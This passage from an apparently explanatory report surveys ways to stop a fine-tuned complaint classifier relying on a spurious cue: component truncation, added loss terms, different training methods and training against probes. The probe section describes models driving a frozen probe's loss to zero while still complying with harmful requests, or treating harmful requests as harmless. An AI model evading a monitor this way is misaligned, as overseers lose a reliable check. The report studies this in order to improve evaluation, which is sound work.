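The gap shrank in all 12 cases. The largest reduction, 68%, is about threefold, less than the fivefold reduction in the paper's abstract. On CivilComments, keeping the weakest components or a random selection did worse, so it matters which components are kept. Training with LoRA, which limits the update from the start, didn't reproduce the effect. At low ranks it sometimes gave a smaller gap, but only because the model had learned the task less well.

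In a fifth task, truncation only undid the fine-tuning instead of separating useful learning from the shortcut. The researchers added a marker to every negative film review in the training data, so the marker predicted the label perfectly. On balanced test reviews, the fine-tuned model had an accuracy of about 51% and a gap of 0.83. Keeping only 5% of the components raised accuracy to 87% and cut the gap to 0.04, but the model had already had an accuracy of 88% and almost no gap before fine-tuning.

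To tell these cases apart, the company should plot accuracy and the gap as it removes components, and mark the starting model's values on the chart. If the gap closes while accuracy stays at the fine-tuned level, truncation may have removed the shortcut selectively. If accuracy and the gap move together towards the starting model's values, truncation is mostly undoing the training. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that their results on the four ordinary tasks may combine the two effects.

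The method needs no retraining, and truncation itself needs no labels for the cue. Choosing how much to keep does need those labels, because the researchers compared truncation levels on test sets balanced by group. The table gives the best level in each case, so its figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

### Adding a term to the loss

Singh's penalty on the alignment between the label and cue directions is one way to change the loss, but it requires texts labelled for the cue. Kowsar, Medri and colleagues (2026), in *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest*, propose another, designed to protect the starting model's existing abilities:

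L = L_task + λ_conf L_conf + λ_anc L_anc.

They choose two separate sets of features using a sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model. The task set contains the features with the largest estimated effect on the task loss. The retention set contains the remaining features that are most active on the task's inputs. L_conf penalises weight changes outside the directions of the task features, and L_anc penalises changes in the activity of the retention features.

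The researchers added both terms to six methods that fine-tune a small number of extra weights. On ten image tasks, CLIP's average accuracy on unrelated images was 82.6% before training, 74.1% after ordinary LoRA and 80.2% with the added terms. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 61.5% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions before instruction training, 27.6% after training with LoRA and 43.5% with the added terms. Accuracy on the new task was usually similar, but there were exceptions, such as a fall from 89.4% to 85.8% on photographs of house numbers.

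Both terms contributed to the result. In a test on aircraft photographs, accuracy on unrelated images was 53.1% with plain LoRA, about 66% with either term alone and 72.0% with both. Forbidding all changes outside the task directions lowered this accuracy to 43.8%.

These experiments measure retention and don't test whether the model relies on a cue. The method could also protect a shortcut. If a feature for "refund" has a large effect on the complaint loss, it will be in the task set, and the penalty will steer the weight changes towards it. The company could remove that feature from the task set by hand, but this is untested.

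### Changing the training method

Models trained with different methods may also respond differently to a cue. Shuieh and colleagues compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains it on answers marked as good or bad.

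One study used three methods to train three sizes of Llama on nine datasets, with a spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one dataset the correct answers contained an irrelevant date, and in another the answers to arithmetic problems always lay between 1 and 5. This gave 162 models, one for each combination of method, size, dataset and percentage.

DPO and KTO were more accurate than SFT on arithmetic at both levels, but SFT was more accurate on most questions about documents, often scoring 0.40 to 0.48 where the other two scored 0.30 to 0.34. All three did badly on most tasks with formatting instructions. Accuracy was sometimes higher at 90% than at 10%.

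A higher score doesn't prove that a method resists shortcuts, since the method may just suit the task. The change in score between 10% and 90% is better evidence, and the paper reports sharper drops for SFT on document questions, even though its scores there were usually higher. The paper's patterns were also in the answers or in the range of examples, whereas "refund" is in the message the model has to classify. The results therefore give the complaint company little reason to switch methods before trying better data.

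### When a probe becomes part of the objective

If the company trains directly on a probe, for instance by penalising activations in which the probe detects "refund", the probe's curve will no longer be independent evidence, because training will be changing the model specifically to improve it. If the probe is frozen, the model could shift every activation by the same amount until the probe no longer detects the word, and its later layers could compensate for the shift. The penalty would fall to zero, but the answers would depend on "refund" as much as before.

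Rewarding a complaint probe could also strengthen the shortcut, because a probe fitted on target texts may mostly detect the word.

Wehner and Fritz, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma 3 1B with DPO and with SFT. For DPO, they used probe scores to choose which of the model's own replies it should prefer. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% or 15%, compared with 11% when they used a text classifier instead. For SFT on toxic comments, they added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, and 35% of replies were toxic, compared with 38% without the penalty. Each figure comes from 100 prompts and one random seed, so the differences between the probe and the classifier, and between SFT with and without the penalty, are not reliable.

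After training that used probes, newly fitted probes still detected toxicity well. With DPO, their AUROC was 0.93 after training on one probe and 0.99 after training on ten, but 0.77 after training on the text classifier. With SFT, the probe used in the penalty had an AUROC of 0.942, newly fitted probes reached 0.973, and probes in the run without a penalty reached 0.974. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mostly lowered the probe's readings without changing how it ranked the texts.

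*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a clearer difference between frozen and updated probes. The study trained models to be less harmful or more honest, using probe readings as the training signal and a second loss term to limit other changes. With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models still complied with many harmful requests. When the probes were updated throughout training, harmful compliance fell substantially, and one model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75.

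New probes could still detect both properties in these models, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the starting models. This is encouraging for monitoring models after such training, but it shows only that the information is still present, and some of that information may come from differences in wording between the labelled texts.

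Training for a better probe score also doesn't specify what the model should do instead. The models trained against harmfulness probes rarely refused openly. They often treated harmful requests as harmless and sometimes produced disrupted text. The researchers could see this only by reading the replies.

### Keeping one test separate

For harmfulness, the same study chose its checkpoints with one set of prompts and assessed them on another. For honesty, it appears to have used the same 100 prompts for both, which can make the improvement look larger than it is.

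The complaint company should keep at least one transfer set and one probe out of both training and checkpoint selection. It should also use the development texts to choose the strength of a penalty and the number of components to keep. If it has balanced the training data for "refund", the reserved transfer set should differ from that data in topic or format.

The company should fit the separate probe to the chosen model using the procedure it chose in advance. This probe may detect many of the same features as one used in training, so the company should also repeat the edit test on new messages. If Run B's flip rate falls from 83% to about 3%, the rate for a neutral edit, and accuracy on the unused transfer set rises, the change has probably worked. If it hasn't and the company adjusts the training again, the next final test will need a new transfer set and probe, because results from the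 current ones will have influenced the next model.
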